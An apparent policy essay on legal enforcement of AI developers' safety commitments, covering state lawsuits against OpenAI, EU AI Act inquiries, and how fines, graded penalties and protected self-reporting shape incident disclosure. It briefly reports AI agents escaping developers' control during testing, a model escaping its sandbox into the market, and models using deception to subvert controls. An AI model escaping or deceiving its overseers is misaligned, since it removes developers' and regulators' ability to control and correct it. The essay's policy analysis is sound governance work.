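In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. In the motion, which thezvi quotes, Florida's lawyers point out that OpenAI itself concedes an existential risk and has asked for government limits. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". thezvi wasn't sure the case had merit, and some commentators doubted it could survive the First Amendment's protection of speech.

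If a court granted Florida's request, OpenAI would need something like a regulator's consent, but there would be no regulator or published criteria. A judge would have to decide what standard the guardrails had to meet and who could approve them. This is a poor way to design a permissioning system, though a court might be the only body able to act quickly in an emergency.

In November California filed the lawsuit that comes closest to accusing a developer of breaking its safety case. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit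 appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. He seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court-ordered changes, and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of a medical implant. The total was that high because hundreds of thousands of communications each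 counted as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more for safety than a penalty of either size.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. A developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

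On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but that her office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

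Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On this reading, a developer could neglect its sandbox for months without breaking the Act, and the Commission could act only once a model had escaped.

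### How penalties change what companies write and report

Larger fines could deter developers from breaking their safety cases, but they would also give developers more reason to word their commitments vaguely. Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic, which published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 just before the law took effect. The framework was much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and defined tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards. The law's maximum fine was only $1 million, and Anthropic might have published an even thinner document if the fine had been larger.

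Penalties can also discourage reporting. Bonta uses OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents against the company. After seeing this, other developers' lawyers may advise their clients to count incidents more narrowly or investigate fewer of them, and officials would then know less about how often safeguards fail.

If a breach carries a $1 million fine and officials have a 20% chance of discovering it, concealing it has an expected cost of $200,000, while reporting it costs the full $1 million. A company that cares only about money will report the breach only if the fine for a reported breach falls below $200,000 or the fine for a concealed one rises above $5 million.

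The effect isn't universal. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. OpenAI was already building such monitoring, and the amendment would have imposed the cost on its rivals too. Companies may accept a stricter duty that applies to everyone, even if they avoid writing one for themselves.

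### Remedies

A law could prevent the thinnest frameworks by requiring minimum content. For each level of danger, a developer might have to name at least one safeguard, say how an outsider could check it, and identify who must stop the activity if the safeguard fails. Legislators wouldn't need to know which safeguard is best. Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards under a public regulator, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts.

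Requiring minimum content would work fairly well against omissions but less well against weak promises, since a developer could still choose a safeguard that places no burden on it. It also wouldn't settle disputes over wording. Legislators could address those by adopting a rule that courts often apply to insurance contracts, which is that an ambiguous sentence is read against the company that wrote it. OpenAI would then have gained nothing by calling its own text ambiguous in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But without required minimum content, this rule would give developers another reason to leave the sentence out.

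Protecting developers that report their own deviations would reduce the incentive to conceal them. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, and the reports help others learn about hazards. An AI developer could get similar treatment if it reported a failed safeguard within a few days and repaired it by an agreed date. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate breaches or the same fault twice, because a developer could otherwise report each breach and carry on. It also shouldn't stop victims from suing for damages.

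SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls can also count. A monitor that fails for a week without anyone getting hurt probably doesn't. Protected reporting would be most useful for these smaller failures, since they give a warning while there is still time to act. Developers can't report failures they don't notice, so they would still need outside tests of their monitoring.

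Under graded penalties, the fine would depend on the company's size, how long the breach lasted and whether the company hid it. Suppose the fine for an unreported breach were 1% of a day's revenue for each day it lasted. Anthropic would pay about $1.8 million a day, or $55 million if a monitor were off for 30 days. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine would be about $11 million, slightly more than the $10 million saved in the earlier example. A developer that reported the fault on the second day and fixed it could pay nothing.

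Under this scheme, a research company with a dangerous model and no customers would owe almost nothing, so the formula would need a minimum based on spending. Officials would also have to establish when the breach began, which they can do only if the developer keeps reliable records. A fine can't recover model weights that a thief has copied. For safeguards whose failure can't be undone, the developer should have to stop as soon as one fails, and someone else should decide when it may resume.
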